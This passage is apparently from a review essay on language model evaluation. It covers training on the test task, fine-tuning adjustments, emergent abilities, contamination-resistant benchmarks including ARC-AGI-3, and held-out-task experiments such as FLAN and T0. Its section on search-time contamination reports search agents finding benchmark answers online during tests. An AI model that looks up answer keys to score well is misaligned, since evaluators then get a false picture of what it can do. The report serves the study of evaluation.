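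The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 solved maths problems. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on each test, which is not statistically significant, and the older models were now ahead on MMLU. The older models gained far more from the tuning, as we would expect if the newer ones had already practised.

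The evidence for equality is more precise on MMLU than on GSM8K. In a related analysis, the standard error of the remaining gap was 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K, so the data are still compatible with a real difference of about six points on GSM8K, which is much less than 19 points.

Moving the split to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, so the exact date matters little. The researchers also divided the models by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of that lead too, though someone who saw only the original scores might have attributed it to the Chinese text.

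### Recreating the gap and changing the format

Equal scores after fine-tuning fit the idea that practice caused the gap, but the tuning might instead have hidden real differences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to recreate the gap by fine-tuning a copy of each older model, except the smallest, on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Further tuning of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test. So practice can produce a gap of this size, and fine-tuning both groups can remove an advantage known to come from practice, but this doesn't prove that practice caused the original gap.

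Changing the format of the questions provided more specific evidence. Suppose the baker problem comes with the options 8, 18, 30 and 43. In a cloze evaluation, the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation counts as its answer. In MMLU's format, the prompt lists the options beside the letters A to D, and the model has to choose "B". The arithmetic is the same, but the second format also requires the model to connect an answer with its letter.

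ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use cloze evaluation. The researchers rewrote both in MMLU's format. The table shows the size of the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

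Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Leaked questions probably don't explain them, because a model that had memorised the answers should also have had an advantage in the usual cloze format. The reverse experiment supports this. When MMLU was given as a cloze test, the newer models' lead fell to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. Their higher MMLU scores therefore seem to come mostly from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more.

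*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also suggests that answering multiple-choice questions is partly a separate skill. It tested a model on the same facts in several formats during training. Sentence completion emerged after 70,000 training steps, open questions after 85,000 and multiple choice after 99,000. Fact verification emerged only in the last stage of pretraining.

There is no comparable format experiment for GSM8K, where the original gap was largest. Solving 600,000 maths problems may teach a model arithmetic as well as make it familiar with the test. Newer models may really be better at school maths because they have practised more.

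### Harder benchmarks

The researchers then tested models on five harder benchmarks. Two of these, GPQA and MuSR, seemed especially unlikely to have leaked, because GPQA's publishers restrict access to it and MuSR was new. Newer models still led by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions reduced both leads to 0.2 points or less. The leads are small, but they suggest that a benchmark can favour models that have practised its format even if none of its questions have leaked.

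On two other benchmarks, newer models kept a significant lead after tuning. Their lead on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Its questions have ten options, whereas most of the tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut the questions to four options, tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant, so the different number of options probably explains part of the remaining gap. On the hardest level of MATH, the lead fell from 1.6 to 1.3 points. This may be because those problems contain much more equation formatting than the tuning data, but newer models may also be better at difficult maths.

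### Abilities that seem to emerge suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at about the level of guessing and performance rises sharply beyond a certain scale. The jump is hard to predict from small models and can make it look as though scale alone has produced a new ability. Performance on both MMLU and GSM8K follows this pattern.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and estimated the point of emergence each time. They also measured how well a straight line relating accuracy to log C fitted the scores, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit. The results for MMLU were:

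| Tuning examples | Point of emergence (FLOPs) | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Practice lowered the threshold by a factor of 23, from roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of the 410-million-parameter one. On GSM8K, 320,000 examples lowered it by a factor of 17. Much of the apparent jump on MMLU therefore seems to reflect the scale at which a model with little practice starts to handle the format.

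The jump on MMLU remained under the Brier score, a continuous measure that uses the probabilities the model gives to the options. It therefore can't be explained entirely by the fact that accuracy is an all-or-nothing measure, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Cloze evaluation gave a smoother curve even when the researchers measured accuracy, which again suggests that the format is responsible.

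These experiments undermine the inference that knowledge or reasoning suddenly appeared at the threshold. They don't explain why larger models learn the format with so little practice. The threshold also still exists for anyone who uses the models without fine-tuning, because only the larger ones can do the test. Before claiming that an ability is emergent, a researcher should fine-tune some small models on the task and check whether they can do it too.

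### Conflicting rankings

Unequal practice also affects which model looks best. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia at comparable levels of compute, and every Pythia model scored at the level of guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same trend. In the earlier version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the adjustment moved models an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and that one model moved 21 places.

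In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a later study from the same group, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined whether the adjustment makes different benchmarks agree. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, without examples in the prompt. They tested each model as it was, then fine-tuned it separately on each benchmark's training data and tested it again.

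They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, one checks whether both rankings put them in the same order, then computes

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after tuning. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ordered a pair of models the same way 76% of the time before tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two maths benchmarks had agreed poorly before tuning, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

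Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ = 0.78), so those benchmark rankings reflect something that was already present before fine-tuning. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

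The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so some of the agreement comes from large models outscoring small ones. Adjusted rankings may therefore be less reliable for choosing between two models of similar size. The study also excluded five benchmarks on which over a fifth of the models had failed to improve with tuning, so the method may work less well on benchmarks in general than on those it kept.

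### Carrying out the adjustment

The tuning data should have the same kind of questions and answers as the test, but it need not come from the same benchmark. Tuning on MMLU's multiple-choice data also closed the gaps on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Details such as the number of options should match, as the MMLU Pro result shows. The data should also be searched for test questions and their semantic duplicates, or the adjustment will itself add contamination.

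The choice of fine-tuning data can change the result considerably. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Evaluators should therefore choose the data before seeing any scores and, if possible, repeat the comparison with a second dataset.

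Every model needs the same amount of tuning, enough that earlier practice stops mattering. An evaluator can test the models at intervals during tuning and continue until the gaps between them level off. A more direct check is to give one copy of a model extra practice before tuning and confirm that its advantage over an unpractised copy disappears once both are tuned.

The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, must also be chosen carefully. Several models in the original study got worse at the standard rate, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a lower rate for those models. Zhang and colleagues tried three rates for every model and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

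The evaluator should report the scores before and after fine-tuning side by side, with the tuning data, the number of examples, the prompt format and the margin of error. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation. In the original study, it took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, compared with about 400 for testing. Some companies also don't make it easy to fine-tune their commercial models, and many benchmarks have no training data.

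Wang and Heckel propose a method for benchmarks without training data. The model first learns the format through reinforcement learning on a single solved example. It then answers the test questions many times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, which requires no further correct answers. The choice of solved example changed accuracy by less than 1%, and models did about as well on test questions kept out of this training.

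Wang and Heckel applied the method to a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27.07%. After the adjustment, the gap almost vanished, although the versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning actually reflect greater familiarity with the task. But their adjustment is itself reinforcement learning on maths problems, so it may have taught the base model some of the skills that the fine-tuned versions had already learned.

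### What an adjusted score says about zero-shot ability

The adjusted score measures how well a model does after a short course of training, so it does not measure zero-shot performance. A user who types an instruction into a model gets its existing ability, including any help from practice and any trouble with the format. For that user, a model that has practised the task is better, regardless of how the models would score after tuning.

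Zhang and colleagues accept this in their paper, where they call the adjusted score a measure of "model potential" and present it as a complement to direct testing. Their abstract on the Max Planck Institute's website goes further and recommends making the adjustment a default part of benchmarking. That would suit someone choosing a model to adapt, but it would be a mistake to drop the direct score. The two scores answer different questions:

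| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Will the model do this task from an instruction, as it is? | Direct score, with the prompt that users will write |
| Which model will do the task best after fine-tuning? | Adjusted score |
| Could unequal practice explain one model's lead over another? | Both scores, and ideally a change of format |
| Can the model do a task it has never practised? | Neither score, without knowledge of the training data |

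Practice and genuine transfer are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same scores before and after tuning. A model that has never seen a multiple-choice question but works out the format from the instruction would get a high direct score and gain little from tuning, just like one that had seen thousands. The adjustment would cancel its lead over a less flexible model, even though that lead was real zero-shot transfer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have good reason to suspect practice in the newer models, because some developers said they had added instruction data and the lead on MMLU depended on the format. Without such evidence, telling practice from transfer requires control over the model's training data.

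## Building tests that the training data cannot contain

Evaluators who cannot control a model's training data can still try to keep their test out of it. They can use questions newer than the data, keep the questions private, generate fresh questions from templates, or set unfamiliar tasks that the model has to work out for itself. None of these four designs protects against every kind of overlap.

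### Questions newer than the training data

LiveBench (2024) regularly adds questions based on recent material such as maths competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench (2024) collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. An evaluator can test a model using only problems that appeared after the model's cutoff, the date at which its developer stopped collecting training text.

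This rules out copies of the questions if the cutoff is right, but a developer may state a cutoff for pretraining and use newer data in later stages. A recent problem also isn't necessarily original. Contest problems draw on a shared set of algorithms, as the CodeForces duplicates showed, so the training data may contain many older problems similar to a new one, along with thousands of solved examples of the same task.

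Problem dates can help separate contamination from difficulty. Suppose one model's training data ends in January and another's in June. If the first model's accuracy falls on problems from February onwards, and the second's falls only on problems from July onwards, contamination is the more likely explanation, because harder problems would have lowered both scores in the same month.

Once the questions are public, the developer of the next model may collect them as training data, so the benchmark's makers have to keep finding new ones. Scores from different months are then hard to compare because the questions have changed.

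### Private questions

Private questions can stay unseen for longer, but only if nobody who trains models has access to them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This became widely known only after OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI kept some problems back for independent checks, and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the benchmark.

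Even if a developer keeps such a promise, access to the problems gives it an advantage. The developer can see which topics its models find hard, choose training data to match, and release the version that scores best. This is training on the test task. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. This figure would be easier to interpret with separate scores for the problems the company could and couldn't see.

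Testing a commercial model can also expose private questions, because the model runs on its developer's servers and the evaluator has to send the questions there. Keeping questions private also does not prevent task contamination, and GSM1k, the private arithmetic test, has the same limit.

### Questions from templates

A template turns one question into many. The baker problem could become "A baker packs N rolls in bags of six and sells M bags", with a program choosing the numbers and computing the answer. A model that had only memorised the answer 18 would fail most versions, so this design rules out recall of particular answers. It does not rule out practice on similar problems, because a model that had learned the template would pass every version.

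Researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic (2024) in this way from 100 GSM8K questions. They generated 50 versions of the 100-question test. Models' scores varied between versions, and most models did worse on the new versions than on the original questions. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

Critics replied that chance could explain much of the variation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of

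√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points. Across 50 versions, the best and worst scores would then typically be about 18 points apart, even if no version was harder than another. The real chance variation should be somewhat smaller, because a model gets some questions right almost every time and others almost never.

The drop from the original questions is also uncertain, because those questions are a single set of 100. Scores dropped for many models, but this is weaker support than it seems because all the models were tested on the same original questions. If the numbers in those questions happened to be easier to work with, every model would do worse on the new versions. Critics noted that the generated numbers were often larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

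The researchers also added an irrelevant remark to each question, and scores fell by far more than chance could explain. But a model can be easily distracted without having seen the test before, so this result is evidence of fragile reasoning rather than contamination.

A generator protects a test only if the evaluator generates the test items after the model's training ends. ZebraLogic also generated its puzzles with a program, but published them as a fixed set, which is how copies could end up in Olmo 3's training data. A developer who has the generator, or can imitate it, can also produce unlimited similar problems to train on.

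### Games without instructions

The most ambitious design tries to make the type of task new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, should win, and should reply with an action.

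The player has to discover everything else: which cells form an object, what each action does, what counts as winning, and which moves lead there. In the game tu93, for example, it has to work out that it is in a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. By then, the record of play includes levels the model has already solved, so these levels are closer to few-shot than zero-shot.

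The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They also checked the games against each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, making the private games harder and giving them different mechanics. They use half of the private games to test commercial models.

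The scoring rewards efficiency. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the level's score is

(h / a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating people. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A score of 30% therefore does not mean that the model solved three games in ten, and a moderate gain in efficiency can raise the score a great deal.

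The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the private games, 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

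Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting. At the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

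Both harnesses gave Astra the same private games, so the 37-point gap reflects how well the model could keep track of its own work. OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. The official harness discarded the reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long.

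These settings contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, but not software built for the benchmark. The adapter score is therefore a reasonable measure of what a user could get from Astra. The Standard score is better for measuring progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

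Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, gives newer scores that ought to be checked against ARC Prize's own leaderboard:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

### Practice on similar games

Because the games were private, Astra probably hadn't seen them. Its performance on them is good evidence that it can handle new games of this type, but it doesn't show that the type itself was new to Astra. Anyone can study the 25 public games, write a program that produces thousands of similar ones, and train a model on them.

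The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour scheme in its written reasoning, even though the prompt presented the grids as numbers and didn't explain which colour each number stood for. This strongly suggests that the model's training data contained ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material helped.

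The ARC Prize Foundation wants official ARC-AGI-3 scores to reflect models that nobody has specially prepared for the games. It can control the prompt and the harness but can't inspect a company's training data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained the model's jump in score. ARC Prize attributes the jump to better reasoning.

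A control benchmark gives some reason for doubt. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. The model scored 43.4, about the same as two competing models, and improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre.

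The pattern is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the puzzle on which Opus 5 did worse is a single case and scores on the two benchmarks may not rise at the same rate. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Under the squared scoring rule, a large jump from that score does not necessarily mean an equally large gain in reasoning.

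Systems built for the benchmark can also do well. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 99% on the public games with a harness that makes existing models write each game's rules as a program and test them. The score is self-reported, and they reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the benchmark's 2026 competition with 72.56%. Entrants can design their systems for these games, so we can't tell from a high score alone whether it reflects general ability or preparation.

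But narrow preparation doesn't always carry over. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Training on similar games would have to cover a wide range of mechanics to explain a score like Astra's. A model that learned from such training to explore and test rules would have gained a useful skill, but ARC-AGI-3 can't test whether it could apply that skill to a different kind of task.

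### Answers found during the test

All four designs keep answers out of the training data, but a model that can search the web may find them during the test. Researchers call this search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied it in search agents, which are models that look up information before they answer. They used three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions; SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions; and GPQA.

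For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark itself, with its correct answers, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged having found it. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole test would be

0.03 × 15 = 0.45 points.

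This is small, but Han and colleagues note that a single point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam. The estimate also covers only one site, and further experiments suggested that the agents could find answers elsewhere. Agents may also have answered some of the affected questions without the leak, which would explain why accuracy didn't fall further.

A question dated after the training cutoff offers no protection if an agent can find its answer online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) recommends private or freshly generated questions, test environments that isolate agents from benchmark material, and published logs of every search and every page an agent opens. Even if an evaluator blocks known sources, the logs can reveal copies of the material on sites the evaluator didn't block.

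### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied when benchmarks become saturated, meaning that they no longer reliably separate the best models. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they examined. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data doesn't prevent it.

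Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index near 1 means the top five are too close to tell apart. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers calculated SE as if a test of n questions had only √n questions.

This choice can greatly change the index. If the top five models score between 88% and 90% on a test of 1,000 questions, the index is 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. With the full 1,000 questions in the formula, it would be 0.13, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues report that the two versions rank benchmarks in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92) but put only 18% of them in the same category. The count of 29 is therefore less reliable than comparisons between benchmarks.

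A more basic weakness of the comparison between public and private benchmarks is that only four of the 60 were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would give p = 0.11 for the difference in saturation rates. The study also used only current scores, so it didn't measure how fast each benchmark became saturated. It gives no evidence that keeping a benchmark private helps, but it can't rule out a considerable benefit.

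It implies even less about contamination, because the index measures how close the top scores are, not how the models achieved them. A private benchmark can become saturated without contamination if several models learn to do the task. If one company trains on a leaked test, its model may score well above the others, which would lower the index. Akhtar and colleagues grouped contamination with other quality problems, such as wrong answers and ambiguous questions. Benchmarks with such problems were more often saturated, but they were also older on average (51.5 months against 30.9).

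The study is more useful for predicting how long a benchmark will stay informative. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the relationship with age was not significant on its own. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Even a test that stays secret may need replacing once every strong model passes it.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends on the sense in which the test has to be new:

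| What should be new | Suitable design | Main cost | How long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Fresh questions from templates | Writing and checking the templates | Indefinitely, if the evaluator generates questions for each test |
| The problem | Questions from after the cutoff, checked for older equivalents | Constant collection and searching | Until developers collect data for the next model |
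| The dataset | Private questions by new writers, in a different style | Expert writers and strict control of access | Until the questions leak or developers imitate them |
| The type of task | Unfamiliar interactive tasks in a secret format | Design and human testing | Until developers can practise on similar tasks |
| The answer format | The same questions in two formats | Very little | Until developers train on both formats |

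These tests vary widely in cost. The ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games and paid each at least $115 per session, for a total of at least about $56,000, excluding bonuses and the cost of making the games. Running Astra on the private games with the Standard harness cost another $26,000. A few dozen templates would be enough to test whether a model can solve new arithmetic problems of a familiar kind.

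Testing whether a model can do a new type of task requires keeping the format secret as well as the questions. The foundation released three preview games in July 2025, eight months before the full launch, so developers had time to practise before official scoring began. A stricter evaluator would describe the format only after testing, and would test several models at once because later models may have trained on the published description.

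Whatever the test design, evaluators should report when the questions were written, when the model's last stage of training ended, who had access to the questions, and what harness and search tools were used. If the model could search the web, they should read the logs before counting its answers. Once a new model's developer could have trained on the questions or close imitations, the benchmark can still measure how well the model does the task, but evaluators need a new test to claim that the task was unseen.

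## Experiments that withhold tasks from training

A benchmark kept out of the training data can show that a model transfers to new tasks, but researchers have to control what the model trains on to find out what made the transfer possible. Pretraining is expensive to repeat, so most of them have controlled the instruction tuning data instead and tested the tuned model on held-out tasks.

### FLAN and its held-out clusters

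In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and named the result FLAN. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Before testing FLAN on a dataset, they tuned a fresh copy of the model without any dataset from the same cluster. If they had held out only one inference dataset, the others would have left thousands of solved examples of the same task in the tuning data. For the inference tests they also removed the paraphrase cluster, because judging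 whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to inference.

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use whichever template did best on labelled development questions, so they are not purely zero-shot. The comparison with untuned LaMDA-PT is more informative, because GPT-3 was a different base model with different training data.

FLAN improved on LaMDA-PT in most clusters, with especially strong results on inference. But on seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which involve finishing a sentence or paragraph, it beat LaMDA-PT on only three. Wei and colleagues explain that an instruction is nearly redundant when the task is already to continue a text. If so, tuning helped mainly where the base model had trouble identifying the task.

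However, LaMDA-PT got GPT-3's prompts, while FLAN got natural instructions, followed in classification tasks by a list of the permitted answers. FLAN's tuning tasks also used such lists, so it had often been trained on a held-out cluster's answer format, though not on its tasks. Some of the gain may come from this earlier training on the format.

### What the ablations changed

In one ablation (an experiment that removes or varies one part of a method), Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and tuned on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose from 49.9% with one tuning cluster to 63.5% with seven and showed no sign of levelling off. Sentiment was the only added cluster that didn't help. The number of datasets also grew from 11 to 39, so the gain could have come from their variety, their number, or both. In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022)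 went up to 1,000 tasks and found that model size mattered less with that many tasks.

In another ablation, the researchers varied model size. Tuning raised scores on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. A general size threshold is doubtful, because in later work similar tuning greatly helped an 11-billion-parameter model.

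The last ablation removed the instructions from one model's tuning data, leaving only inputs and outputs, and replaced them in another's with labels such as "[Translation: WMT 14 to French]". Both models did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out clusters, so practice at many tasks was not enough by itself. This is weaker evidence that FLAN understood its instructions in any detail, because the model tuned without instructions was first given them in the test, which would put it at a disadvantage regardless. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed either the task description or the worked example from similar tuning data, and performance fell less than one would expect.

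### T0 and implicit multitask learning

Radford and colleagues speculated that GPT-2 learned tasks from natural demonstrations in web text. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, call this implicit multitask learning. They asked whether explicit multitask learning, from datasets labelled and phrased as tasks, could produce zero-shot ability directly and in a smaller model.

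T0 has 11 billion parameters. The researchers held out four types of task at once: natural language inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. Thirty-six volunteers wrote the prompts. The researchers reported the median score over all the prompts for each dataset and used no examples from held-out tasks to choose a prompt or a version of the model. T0's results are therefore less open to selection bias than FLAN's count of 20 in 25.

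T0 beat its base model on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine, with about a sixteenth as many parameters. A single prompt per tuning dataset was enough for a substantial gain. Raising the average to 5.7 prompts improved the median score on eight datasets and made T0 less sensitive to wording on seven. GPT-3 was very sensitive to wording, and nine of the ten prompts the researchers gave it for one inference test produced scores close to guessing.

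These results show that explicit practice on many tasks can produce transfer to others, but not that implicit practice produced GPT-3's abilities, because nobody removed the natural demonstrations from GPT-3's data. Sanh and colleagues suspect that much of the practice in pretraining was explicit. Many web pages list trivia questions with their answers, and such lists are ordinary training data for question answering.

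How far T0 had to transfer is also a matter of judgement. Its tuning data included paraphrase identification, which FLAN's developers had removed because they considered it too similar to natural language inference. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy, and they grouped datasets more by format than by the skill required.

### A few tasks may do most of the work

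Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, found that training on a small number of key tasks, mostly question answering, beat training on the full mixture. Removing those tasks hurt performance substantially. The researchers could identify the key tasks without looking at the test tasks, by training on one task at a time and measuring how well that training carried over to each of the others.

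This need not contradict the FLAN ablation, where adding task clusters kept helping, because a larger collection is more likely to include the useful tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that question answering gives a model general knowledge that transfers widely. A simpler possible explanation is that most benchmarks are questions with short answers, so training on question answering gives the model practice in their format. Giving the same held-out tests in two formats, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would help to decide between these explanations. If the benefit disappeared when the tests no longer looked like questions, it would be hard to attribute it to general knowledge.

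### Following instructions without instruction tuning

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to follow instructions without being shown how they relate to answers. They tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on 1,030 good answers to varied requests, but replaced every request with an empty string. They then gave the models new requests and had a language model compare their answers with those of normally tuned versions. Equal quality would mean winning 50% of the time. Llama 2 won 43.3% of comparisons after training on answers alone, while its untuned base model won 2.4%. The figures for OLMo were 43.7% and 4.7%.

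The base models evidently had some grasp of which answer belongs to which request. To measure it, the researchers drew two request-and-answer pairs at random and checked whether

p(answer 1 | request 1) > p(answer 2 | request 1).

Untuned Llama 2 ranked the right answer above another request's answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the normally tuned version and 50% for guessing. A base model may therefore rank the right answer higher and still produce neither, because it gives a higher probability to some other text, such as another request in the same style.

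Hewitt and colleagues next tuned the models on one narrow task at a time. The table shows how often each version beat the normally tuned model on general requests.

| Tuning data | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

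A model tuned only on arithmetic problems from GSM8K could explain how US states got their names, although it tended to end its answers with the four hash signs that mark the solution in that dataset. The exception was the model tuned on chess, which answered almost every request with a chess game. This may be because nearly all the games in its training data open with one of a few moves, which the model learned to produce whatever the input.

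Even training turned out to be unnecessary. The researchers wrote three rules by hand: make the end of the answer gradually more likely, penalise words already used, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. They multiplied the probabilities from these rules by those from Llama 2,

p(word | text) = p_base(word | text) · p_rules(word | text) / Z,

where Z makes the results add up to 1. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules contain no information about recipes or state names, so whatever the answers got right came from pretraining.

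This, together with the small amount of tuning in FLAN (less than 2% of the number of pretraining steps), is strong evidence that tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Tuning may still teach something, since a model that wins 24% of comparisons is clearly worse than its rival, and tuning with explicit instructions beat tuning on answers alone in both models. The requests also resembled what people ask on the web. Natural language inference rarely appears there in that form, so FLAN and T0 may have learned more about that task from tuning than Llama 2 learned about recipes.

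### Held out of tuning is not held out of training

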